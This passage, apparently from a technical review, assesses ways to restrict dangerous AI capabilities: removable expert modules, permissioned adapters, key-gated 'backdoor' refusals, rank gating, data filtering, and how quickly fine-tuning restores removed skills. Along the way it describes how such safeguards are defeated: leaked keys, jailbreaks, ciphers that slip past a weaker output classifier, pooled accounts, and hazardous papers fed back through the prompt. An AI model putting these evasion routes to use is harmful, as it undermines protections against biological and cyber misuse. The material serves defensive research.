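| Qwen3.5, hacking | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, hacking | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4, hacking | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

Removing the new experts lowered the biology scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 by only about a third, and Gemma 4's by about a sixth, counting only points above the 25% expected from guessing. The knowledge behind the remaining points stayed in the original experts and in the shared parameters, which REX keeps frozen while it moves knowledge.

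The clean-up lowers the score much further, probably by scrambling the signal that reaches the later layers rather than by erasing the knowledge. In Qwen3.5 it changed the experts in only three of the 40 layers, so any knowledge stored in the other 37 is presumably still there, but the model can't use it.

This might also explain why the score jumps back to 80.8% when the new experts are restored. Jin and colleagues conclude from this that the new experts store the knowledge. Those experts must store some of it, since removing them before any clean-up lowered the score by 18.9 points. But they also let virology text bypass the scrambled experts, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

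A developer who cared only about the public version's test score might do better to skip the new experts. Cleaning up the original Qwen3.5 lowered its biology score to 41.6% and reduced its MMLU score by only 0.6 points. The case for REX is that the removal withstands later fine-tuning better, and that the developer also gets a version for vetted users that keeps the skill.

That version is somewhat worse than the original. Before post-training, Intern-S2 with its new experts attached scored 61.9% in biology, down from 83.4%. Post-training closed most of this gap, and across the six runs the full versions scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below an original model with the same post-training.

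To test whether removing any eight experts per layer would hurt performance on biology questions, Jin and colleagues also cut randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2. Over five random draws, the average WMDP-Bio score was 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before the cut. Cutting the new experts instead lowered the score to 64.3%, though the effect on MMLU was about the same as with the random cuts.

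The individual training rules make less difference. With only the rule about which text updates which experts, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% after the cut. Adding the two router losses lowered this to 65.9%, and also hiding the new experts from general text lowered it to 64.3%. Hiding them without the router losses gave 70.2%, which is worse than doing neither. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

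### Training the part separately and plugging it in

REX is complicated because it is meant to separate knowledge that is already mixed. A developer can avoid this by keeping restricted text out of the main model's training data and training a separate part on it, as Roland and colleagues did with their adapters. The Allen Institute for AI built a much larger example, FlexOlmo, for organisations such as hospitals that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data.

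In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) began with a public model of 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy of the model and adds a second expert to every layer, initialized as a duplicate of that layer's feedforward network. The owner freezes the rest of the model and trains only the new expert, and the router's weights for it, on 50 billion tokens of their own data. The experts can be combined later because each was trained alongside the same frozen model. When experts were trained without this shared frozen model, the combined model's average score on 24 tasks dropped from 46.7 to 38.8.

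For each token x, the router scores expert i as rᵢ · x plus a constant, where rᵢ is a list of numbers specific to that expert. To join the experts, a developer stacks these lists into one router. To remove an expert, the developer deletes it and its list, without retraining anything.

No other part of the model has trained on that owner's data, so deleting the expert removes the data's influence completely. Neither REX nor GRAM can guarantee complete removal.

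Removing the data doesn't always remove the skill. When Shi and colleagues took out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at other tasks. But the news expert had added little. The full FlexOlmo scored only 80.7 at news writing, and the public model scored 76.0 even though they had filtered news articles out of its training data. The maths expert matters far more, since the public model scored 8.2 in mathematics and FlexOlmo scored 48.5.

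A plug-in virology expert would therefore be a useful switch only if the main model knew very little virology. How much it knows depends on how much hazardous text the filter misses.

Training the experts separately doesn't seem to lower performance much. In a test with four sets of data, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the sets together scored 46.3 with the same computing power and 51.5 with twice as much.

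Sharing an expert can also leak some of the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and checked whether the models could continue the text almost word for word. A model trained directly on the maths data did so for 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo for 0.7%, and a model not trained on the data for 0.1%. Such leaks could matter to a laboratory if the text itself is dangerous.

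Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found in *FlexMoRE* that most of FlexOlmo's experts don't need to be as large as they are. They compressed the difference between each expert and the public model's own network into a smaller part that works like a LoRA adapter. This reduced the combined model from 33.3 billion parameters to 10.8 billion and raised its average score from 45.5 to 47.2. Reasoning tests needed larger adapters than knowledge tests. If hazardous subjects follow the same pattern, a part that holds facts about pathogens could be small, while one for finding software flaws would have to be larger.

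Companies might also use plug-in parts to protect private data. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system in which some adapters are trained on raw data and others on versions with the personal details masked or replaced. The system's gating module loads adapters for each request.

Adding experts to a model that has already been through post-training is harder. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried this with experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. When they froze the shared parameters, as FlexOlmo does, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 scored by a model without that training. When they let the embeddings and the output layer change too, it scored 46.4. For maths and code, they unfroze all the shared parameters during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards correct answers.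 They averaged the different versions of these parameters when they merged the experts.

The combined model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. But the averaged parameters retain some of what each expert learned from its data, so deleting an expert no longer removes all of it. Morrison and colleagues tested adding and upgrading experts, which doesn't show how much of a skill would remain after its expert was deleted.

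### What each approach costs

| Method | What the developer needs | Training in the tests | What is left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX | A finished mixture-of-experts model | 210–270 million tokens for biology or 9–12 million for hacking, plus the clean-up | Most of the knowledge, until the clean-up |
| FlexOlmo | A main model that knows little of the subject | 50 billion tokens per expert | Whatever the main model knows |
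| GRAM | A new pretraining run with at least partly labelled data | The whole pretraining run | About what a filtered model knows |

REX needs by far the least training of the options for a developer who already has a model, since FlexOlmo's public model alone took a trillion tokens to train. REX also doesn't need the original training data. However, Jin and colleagues ran it separately for biology and hacking, so they haven't shown that one model can have an independent switch for each.

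Plug-in experts suit a provider that expects to add subjects over time. Morrison and colleagues note that adding an expert takes about the same amount of compute however many the model already has, whereas retraining has to cover every subject again. But a developer that replaces the main model has to retrain all the experts.

If a developer is about to pretrain a model anyway, building the modules in with GRAM wastes only a few per cent of compute on general text. Earlier methods wasted far more. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained with the original form of gradient routing ended with about the same loss that a loosely filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

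Plug-in designs also have a weakness if the main model is public, because anyone who can download it can train an expert for it. Someone with a collection of hazardous text could build their own virology expert even if the official one were withheld.

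## Can one model give different users different skills?

A provider can keep one copy of a modular model's weights on its servers and run it differently for each customer. Each request includes a credential, such as a login or an API key (a long password that software sends automatically). A gateway program receives the request before it reaches the model, checks the credential, and looks up the account's capability profile. The serving software then runs the model with the modules in that profile turned on.

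Every step can fail. Someone may steal the credential or borrow it from a colleague. The stored profile may be out of date because a researcher has left the laboratory, or wrong because an insider edited it. A bug may make the software ignore the profile. Even if every step works, some of the skill may lie outside the module, where every user can access it. The provider also can't control who reads an answer once it has been sent.

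In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) designed a system like this for organisations whose staff have access to different data. Data with the same access rules forms a domain, and each domain gets its own LoRA adapter. The gateway stores each user's list of domains on the server, where the user can't edit it, and attaches the list to every query. *Permissioned LLMs* proves that, if nobody tampers with credentials, each answer uses only the adapters for the user's domains and the parameters all users share. The proof doesn't cover what the shared parameters already contain, which matters for hazardous subjects because an ordinary base model contains some virology knowledge before anyone adds an adapter.

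An auditor can test such a system by logging in as two users who have no domains in common and sending the same question from both accounts. The user with access to the question's domain should get a clearly better answer. On short factual questions from ten domains, using the wrong adapter lowered accuracy by up to about 50 percentage points.

Users with several permissions are harder to serve. When Jayaraman and colleagues turned on several adapters and averaged their outputs, performance collapsed beyond two domains. Merging the adapters in advance worked better but still lowered performance as the number grew. Training a separate adapter for each combination of domains worked best, but n domains can require up to 2ⁿ adapters. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Seetha and colleagues, 2026) found that whether two adapters change the weights in similar directions only weakly predicts whether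 they will interfere, so a provider has to test them together. GRAM's modules can all be on at once and have not shown this interference so far.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing up a model's parameters is impractical because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability without harming the model. It proposes steering the model's internal activations instead. The GRAM results suggest that dividing the parameters is more practical than the paper claims when a developer separates the subjects during pretraining, but REX's trouble with knowledge left in the original experts fits the paper's argument.

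### Models that answer only to a key

A provider could also leave the weights whole and train the model to check permissions itself. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer restricted questions in detail when the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) contained a secret key of ten random tokens, and to refuse when the key was missing. The key works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.

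In a test that restricted medical questions, a model with 8 billion parameters was 99.8% accurate at distinguishing requests it should answer from those it should refuse. Its general performance barely changed. Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and none worked.

Guessing a key is hard, but an authorised user can leak it, and then anyone can use it. Liu and colleagues note that their key is fixed, which makes credentials hard to update, and that it allows only two levels of access. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues have the system add a subtle signal to each query to show whether the user is authorised, so users don't have to type a password.

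In both designs the knowledge stays in the active weights, and the model is only trained to refuse to use it. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning may therefore defeat the lock, as they do other trained refusals. (Researchers build similar "password-locked" models to test whether they can bring out a hidden skill.) By contrast, a user's prompt cannot turn on a masked module, and a deleted module is no longer in the model.

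Trained habits also work poorly when permissions are complicated. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test based on fictional organisations in which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several interacting access rules. *AC-LoRA* instead uses software outside the model to select adapters that match the query from those the user has permission to use.

### Withdrawing part of a matrix

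Rank gating takes computation away from a model that has no modules. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, replace a matrix W with a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_R a_R

Each a is a row of numbers and each b is a column. A piece multiplies the input by its row to get a single number, and then scales its column by that number. Setting the control to level r keeps the first r pieces and drops the rest:

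W(r) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_r a_r

Each level therefore includes everything available at the levels below it. The method is named after the matrix's maximum rank, which equals the number of pieces.

Lowering an ordinary model's rank by dropping pieces of it quickly ruins the model, so Rauba and colleagues first fine-tune it to work at many ranks. In each training step, they run the model once at full rank and once at a random lower rank, and train on both losses. They then raise the rank only when a request needs it, such as when the model is uncertain of its answer. In a model with half a billion parameters, they also found settings that lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, and left other subjects about the same. They caution that prompting or fine-tuning may recover the suppressed skills.

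Vanagas and colleagues use rank gating to give each user a fixed profile. In Qwen3-1.7B, they put a separate control on each of 84 matrices, three in each of 28 layers. Each control has ten levels, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible profiles, too many to test. One forward and one backward pass give a rough estimate of how much each level of each control would hurt performance in each subject. The search then measures a shortlist of profiles and keeps those that raise perplexity on ordinary text by no more than 10%. The process took about 45 GPU-hours, and adding another user requires repeating only the search.

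### Meets and joins

Profiles built from ordered controls form a lattice, which means that any two profiles have a meet (the highest profile at or below both) and a join (the lowest profile at or above both).

Suppose a model has one control for virology and one for hacking, each with levels from 0 to 3, and we write a profile as (virology, hacking). Then (1, 3) restricts virology and (3, 1) restricts hacking. A user under both restrictions gets the meet, which takes the lower level of each control:

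meet of (1, 3) and (3, 1) = (1, 1)

If one user has the first profile and another has the second, and they share their answers, the join describes what they can reach between them. It takes the higher level of each control:

join of (1, 3) and (3, 1) = (3, 3)

The two users together have the full model.

Vanagas and colleagues prove that a restriction still holds when a provider adds another one, assuming that turning a control down never raises the model's score. The combined profile, called the meet, sets every control at or below its level in both original profiles. Under this assumption, the model can't score higher on a restricted subject with the meet than with either original profile.

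The assumption that turning down a control never raises a score is false for individual controls. Turning down one control at a time raised the score on a group of questions in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. Combined profiles did better. On questions that the search hadn't used, no combination undid more than 2.4 points of an existing restriction, and none of these reversals was statistically significant.

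### Most of the gains shrank on new questions

Before measuring anything, Vanagas and colleagues split each test in half. They searched for profiles on one half and looked at the held-out half only once, at the end. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3-1.7B lost with each profile, first on the search half and then on the held-out half. A negative number means the score rose. The biology, chemistry and hacking questions come from WMDP, and the neighbouring subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science.

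| Questions | Restrict biology | Restrict chemistry | Restrict hacking | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 → 3.8 | 5.2 → 3.9 | 1.6 → 3.8 | 8.6 → 6.1 |
| Chemistry | 6.7 → 4.5 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 7.4 → 4.9 | 6.1 → 9.0 |
| Hacking | 0.4 → 0.2 | −0.1 → 0.9 | 3.4 → −1.0 | 2.3 → 0.3 |
| Neighbouring subjects | −2.9 → 1.7 | −1.7 → 2.3 | −2.3 → 0.6 | 6.4 → 4.1 |

The biology profile lost half its effect on the held-out questions, and the chemistry profile lost two thirds. The hacking profile made the model worse at biology and chemistry but no worse at hacking. The apparent improvements in neighbouring subjects also turned into losses. A search through many profiles will favour some that do well on its questions by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new questions.

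The effects that remain are small. Turning on the biology profile lowered the model's accuracy on held-out biology questions from 65% to about 61%, when guessing would get 25%. It lowered the chemistry score by more. A provider couldn't rely on this to keep hazardous biology from the public.

SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size from a different family, gave similar results. The drop in biology shrank from 10.1 points to 6.1, and the drop in hacking from 7.9 to 2.5. The chemistry profile lowered the chemistry score by 7.4 points on the search half and raised it by 4.1 on the held-out half. The search did not find a hacking profile that stayed within the 10% limit on perplexity in either model.

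### Why harmless restrictions can do harm together

The effects of the restrictions roughly added up. In Qwen3, the biology and chemistry profiles each lowered the held-out biology score by just under 4 points, and together they lowered it by 6.8. But damage to useful skills can also add up, and testing each profile separately may not reveal it.

A model gets a multiple-choice question right when the correct option scores higher than the others. Suppose the correct option leads by 1.0 and each of two profiles reduces the lead by 0.6. With either profile alone, the lead is 0.4 and the answer is still right. With both, the lead is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. If every question is like this, each profile looks harmless when tested alone, but the model fails every question when both are on. The maximum damage from a combination therefore can't be calculated from the damage each profile does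 alone. On a restricted subject, this effect helps the provider, which wants the model to answer wrongly there.

In SmolLM2, no single profile changed the model's score on distant subjects, such as philosophy and US history, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A provider therefore has to test every combination it intends to serve, which offsets some of the savings from having only one model.

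These scores are also averages over a fixed set of questions, so a profile could lower the average and leave the few most dangerous answers intact. Vanagas and colleagues leave open how well rank gating would work against users who adapt their prompts to get around it.

### Users who pool their answers

Two users who share answers can send each question to whoever has access, so together they can do at least as well on every subject as the better of the two. One person with two accounts can do the same. Turning modules off for some users won't solve this problem, because no per-user scheme can stop a vetted virologist from forwarding an answer to a friend. The provider can look for accounts that seem to work together.

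Rank gating adds its own problem because two profiles can restrict the same skill through different controls. The biology and hacking profiles for Qwen3 each lowered the held-out biology score by 3.8 points, but they turned down different matrices, so their join is the full model, with no restriction on biology. Two users who share answers still can't run the model at the join, so judging a group by its join is cautious. Vanagas and colleagues use this standard because tests of each member's profile don't show a provider that the group is safe.

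With one module per skill, this particular problem disappears. If neither user's profile includes the virology module, their join doesn't include it either.

### Using a module as an alarm

Gateway schemes set each user's access before the model starts to answer. Wybitul instead proposes checking credentials only when the answer requires them, so most people would never have to verify anything. A classifier assigns the model's output to a risk category, which the system checks against the user's verified credentials.

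Wybitul suggests starting with two categories. Users would need no verification for everyday questions and general programming. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, they would need an email address from a recognised institution and confirmation of their affiliation from an authorised person. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking. The provider would publish the requirements so researchers could get their credentials in advance. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. When the classifier was unsure, the system would let the answer continue but log it for review.

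An ordinary output classifier could do the sorting, but a provider that wants fast replies will tend to use one much less capable than the model it monitors. An attacker can exploit this gap, for instance by using a cipher that the model can follow but the classifier can't. Wybitul proposes putting the detector inside the model. The developer would use gradient routing to train a small virology module, and would also train a gate to turn it on whenever the model needs that knowledge. When the gate opens, the system would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they are insufficient.

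Wybitul's module is available on every request, unlike a GRAM module, which is off for users without permission. The system relies on detecting when the model uses the module. This lets users ask both ordinary and restricted questions from one account, which is convenient, but it makes a missed detection more serious.

Wybitul reports no experiments and acknowledges that false alarms and missed detections are both open problems. The scheme also depends on the model needing the module. The GRAM experiments give some reason to doubt that it will, since their core was deliberately trained on part of the restricted text. The vaccine laboratory's question about viral surface proteins is a hard case because part of the answer is ordinary immunology. If the core can answer it without the module, the gate may stay shut, and the system would then never check who is asking.

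## Which dangerous skills can be separated from useful ones?

A dangerous skill can be confined to a module only if the core model does not also need it. If ordinary users need a core that understands how cells copy DNA, the model will give a weapon-maker the same explanation whether the virology module is on or off. This overlap between wanted and unwanted abilities is called entanglement. Anthropic says some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including data filtering and GRAM, to separate them cleanly.

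Dangerous and useful skills overlap partly in their language. Attackers and defenders write about the same system calls, and weapon-makers and drug-makers use the same reaction equations. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models therefore represent harmless and hazardous requests similarly in their early layers, and that the representations mostly diverge in deeper ones. It calls the entanglement an intrinsic property of how transformers represent text.

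"Intrinsic" is probably too strong, because training can change how entangled two subjects are. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six copies of a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. They used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps, which separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then left the biology part in place and tried three standard methods of unlearning biology on each copy.

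When the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, two of the methods had done about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the best-separated models as in the most entangled one. With the third method, the damage was lower by a factor of only about 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped.

Subjects related to biology were harder to protect. Medicine, chemistry and earth science moved only about two thirds as far from biology as unrelated subjects did, and unlearning damaged them more. A training method can change where a model stores the knowledge that biology and medicine share, but the model still needs that knowledge for medicine.

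### Facts, skills and reasoning

A laboratory protocol consists of facts about materials, quantities, temperatures and steps. Much of it is hard to work out from general principles, so a model that has never seen the protocol will probably get details wrong. In principle, such facts can be removed from a model. Roland and colleagues found that turning off GRAM's virology module made words such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict in a sentence about a dormant herpes virus.

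A model learns to find flaws in code from a great deal of ordinary code, bug reports and corrections, not from any single document, and the same material teaches it to debug. A developer might be able to remove the more specialised part of the skill, such as using a memory error to break into a system, but removing the ability to notice the error would also make the model a worse programmer.

General reasoning has no separate hazardous part to remove. A model that can plan a yeast experiment and work out why the experiment failed can do much the same for a pathogen, once it has the relevant facts. To reduce this risk, the developer can withhold those facts or make the model worse at reasoning about everything.

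A test of knowledge is easily mistaken for a test of skill. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on 40 million tokens of academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, about 60 times as much. Turning the module off made the model worse at predicting security papers. But any ability the model had to spot flaws in programs probably came from the code, so it would have stayed in the core.

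### What removing biology costs

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether filtering could remove weapons knowledge without harming knowledge of ordinary science. They pretrained pairs of models. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered text, and the other learned from the same number of documents after a classifier had removed those it judged could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

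Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, Chen and colleagues calculate the reduction as

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

They found no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology. When they made the filter stricter, scores fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge. The filter removed a third of that. The experiment doesn't show what else a model with a lot of hazardous knowledge would lose if a filter removed most of it.

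Chen and colleagues also found it hard to draw the boundary between harmful and harmless documents. A classifier built on a much larger model was the best at telling them apart in a test set the team had generated with AI. Yet when they added it as a second stage of the filter, the WMDP score rose slightly. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the generated ones, and that a written definition of harm may miss distinctions that a classifier can learn from examples.

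Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed far more of a subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous capability and tried to keep biology. Their filter removes individual tokens, so a news report about a war can stay in the training data without its sentence on a parasitic disease. In their largest model (1.8 billion parameters), filtering tokens hurt performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents had the effect of a cut by a factor of about 30.

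The model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It still used medical terms, but incorrectly. For example, it said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change.

At least in a small model, a developer can remove a large body of knowledge with fairly little loss of other knowledge, and that loss is mainly in closely related subjects. REX showed the same pattern with heavier losses, lowering Qwen3.5's score by 20 points in related subjects and by less than 3 elsewhere.

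Rathi and Radford warn that their classifier identifies text about medicine, which isn't always the text that makes a model better at medicine. For example, a statistics textbook might help a model interpret a drug trial, but a medical filter wouldn't remove it.

### Predicting how a virus assembles

A result Anthropic reported when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 suggests that some hazardous ability comes from general competence. Each model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The answers came from unpublished experiments on candidates developed by Dyno Therapeutics, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

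Anthropic's Mythos-class models did better at the task than protein language models, which are specialised for working with proteins, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for it. The same ability could help someone improve a gene therapy or design a dangerous virus.

Removing a collection of dangerous protocols wouldn't stop the models if they managed this by reasoning from ordinary biology. But even a model that wasn't trained for the task may have learned from many papers about these viruses during pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much of the ability came from reasoning and how much from specialist knowledge that a module could hold. A developer could find out by giving the same task to a model with its virology module off. According to Anthropic, shell assembly is also the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so success at it doesn't mean that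 a model can design a whole virus.

Anthropic responded at launch by sending most biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It broadened the restriction partly because models had become better at real scientific work.

A model's ability can also come partly from its tools. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled people at designing proteins when it had specialised design software and no human help. It produced strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 targets. Turning off a module would not change that software, although the model might become worse at using it.

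### Better at coding, about the same at hacking

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber capabilities relative to its other abilities.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives these results from the model's system card. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises, and CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. In the last test, the model tries to exploit the Firefox browser.

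| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Ordinary programming improved over the same period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes a notable gain over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. The Decoder also reports significant gains in reasoning about biological molecules.

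A successful differential reduction would produce better coding with flat hacking scores, but the evidence that the reduction caused this pattern is weak. Opus 4.6 had already scored 96% on Cybench, which left little room for improvement. At least one hacking skill also improved, since Opus 4.7 partially exploited Firefox in 45.2% of attempts, up from 22.8% for Opus 4.6.

The large gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview doesn't settle the question either, because Mythos Preview is generally more capable. The useful comparison would be with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the reduction. The UK's AI Security Institute also assessed the model, but thezvi says only that the result was as expected.

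In addition to the reduction, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block high-risk cyber requests. It also invited security professionals to apply for access.

Results from the research models described earlier also suggest that hacking is hard to separate from useful skills. REX lowered Gemma 4's school mathematics score by almost 18 points, and rank gating produced no usable hacking profile.

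### Giving the model what it lacks

Even a clean removal may not last if the model can get the knowledge back. A user can paste research papers into the prompt, and an agent can search the web. A future model might keep learning after its release, or work out the missing facts itself. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to attackers who supply dangerous information in the prompt, as models trained on filtered data are.

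Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a large enough model could learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that slipped through the filter, or from a few examples it finds by searching. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from occasional snippets in its English training documents.

Roland and colleagues, who developed GRAM, reply that the provider of a hosted model can monitor the text that users supply, and that processing millions of tokens of virology takes more computing power than using a model already trained on the subject.

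For a hosted model, the extra cost is small and would by itself deter very few attackers. At Anthropic's launch price for Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens, reading all 40 million tokens of GRAM's virology data once would cost $400. An attacker who needed only a hundred papers of 10,000 tokens each would pay $10. However, a model may not learn as much from reading papers in a prompt as from training on them, and the attacker has to supply them again in each new session.

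The stronger point is that a provider can monitor what a user uploads and what the user's own search software passes to the model. Rathi and Radford add that an advanced model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length about the hazardous subject before answering, which would give a classifier more to examine.

However, a vaccine laboratory and an attacker might upload the same papers. If the monitor has to distinguish between them, the provider still faces the problem that modules were supposed to solve. The provider could instead limit large uploads of virology papers to accounts that have the virology module. The monitor would then only have to recognise the subject, which is easier than recognising the purpose, but this rule would also turn away some students and unaffiliated researchers.

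Continued learning is easier to control on a hosted model, because the provider chooses what the model trains on. The provider could send new virology text to the virology module, as GRAM does in pretraining. Knowledge that the model derives itself is harder to control, since no suspicious document enters the prompt. The classifier would have to detect this knowledge in the model's reasoning or answer.

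Nobody monitors how an open-weight model is used. The holder can supply any document, connect any search tool and read the answers in private, so only the second half of the GRAM developers' reply still applies. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from an open-weight model's pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats, but Rathi and Radford note that this filtering did not withstand attacks that supplied the missing information in the prompt.

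Pretraining text is also largely public, so a determined person could look up much of what a developer deletes and give it back to the model. Deletion is probably most effective against people who don't know which documents they need, and it will hinder them less as search agents improve.

### How separable each hazard looks

The last column of the table is a judgement, and most of the evidence for removal comes from models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

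| Hazard area | What the ability mostly consists of | Main evidence | How separable it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and facts about particular pathogens | Knowledge | Filtering and GRAM remove much of the specialist knowledge in small models | Fairly separable, at some cost to biology and medicine |
| Nuclear physics | Specialist knowledge | Turning off GRAM's module mainly affects technical terms | Fairly separable, but the cost to neighbouring physics is unknown |
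| Chemical weapons | Knowledge that overlaps with ordinary chemistry | Strict filtering harms ordinary chemistry, and rank gating gave weak or inconsistent results | Uncertain |
| Predicting how genetic changes affect a virus | Reasoning combined with biological knowledge | Mythos-class models did well without explicit training | Probably hard to separate |
| Finding software flaws | A skill shared with debugging | Opus 4.7 improved at coding and scored about the same on CyberGym, but the cause is unclear | Probably hard to separate |
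| Turning flaws into working attacks | A more specialised skill | Opus 4.7 rarely completed a Firefox exploit, but its partial successes doubled | Possibly separable in part |

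## How easily does fine-tuning bring a disabled skill back?

How hard it is to restore a disabled skill depends on what the person restoring it already has. Someone who has a masked module, such as one of GRAM's, only has to change the module's setting. A developer who publishes a model with its virology module masked has therefore published that module too.

Someone whose copy of the model lacks the module has to train the skill back in or get the module from someone who has it. How much training is needed depends largely on whether the rest of the model still contains the relevant knowledge.

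### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* cites a series of studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid a safeguard. Two early ones attacked models that had been through unlearning: Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) and a paper by Łucki and colleagues that looked at unlearning from an attacker's side. Jain and colleagues had offered an explanation in 2023, which was that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's abilities and usually just adds a thin "wrapper" over them that a little more fine-tuning removes.

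Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. In their models trained on children's stories, MaxEnt lowered the compute ratio on the removed topics to 0.84. Fine-tuning for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic raised it to 0.98, almost back to normal.

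The same fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for data filtering. A GRAM model with its module deleted therefore relearned the topics about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, which is close to the best a removal method can do.

### Missing knowledge takes more text to teach

For virology and the other three real subjects, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject, or 1.3% of what the module had trained on. They made up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the best result. GRAM, adapters and filtering resisted the fine-tuning about equally well, but it mostly reversed the removal done with MaxEnt.

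Half a million tokens is about fifty papers of 10,000 tokens each, and a determined attacker could collect far more. Roland and colleagues call an attacker with only this much text a limited adversary. They expect more text or computing power to partly restore the skill even in a filtered model.

They also found that the sample restored less of the skill in larger models. But the sample stayed the same size while the general training data grew a hundredfold, so the trend may reflect the attacker's fixed amount of data more than any added resistance in the larger models.

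Shilov and colleagues took the Wikipedia model from which SGTM had removed biology and fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million, and one trained on loosely filtered data needed 85 million, but a model that had unlearned biology through RMU, the method REX uses for its clean-up, needed only 13 million.

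The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and relearning the subject after SGTM took about two thirds as much. This is good evidence that little knowledge of biology was left in the remaining weights.

Some filters delay relearning much more than others. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing the filter that removed individual tokens took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing RMU, while undoing the filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. A document filter leaves scattered medical sentences in the training data, and the model presumably learns enough from them to speed up later fine-tuning.

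The largest language-model test of this kind is in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, dropping every one that contained at least two terms from a list compiled from hazardous biology papers.

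O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text related to biological threats for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to REX

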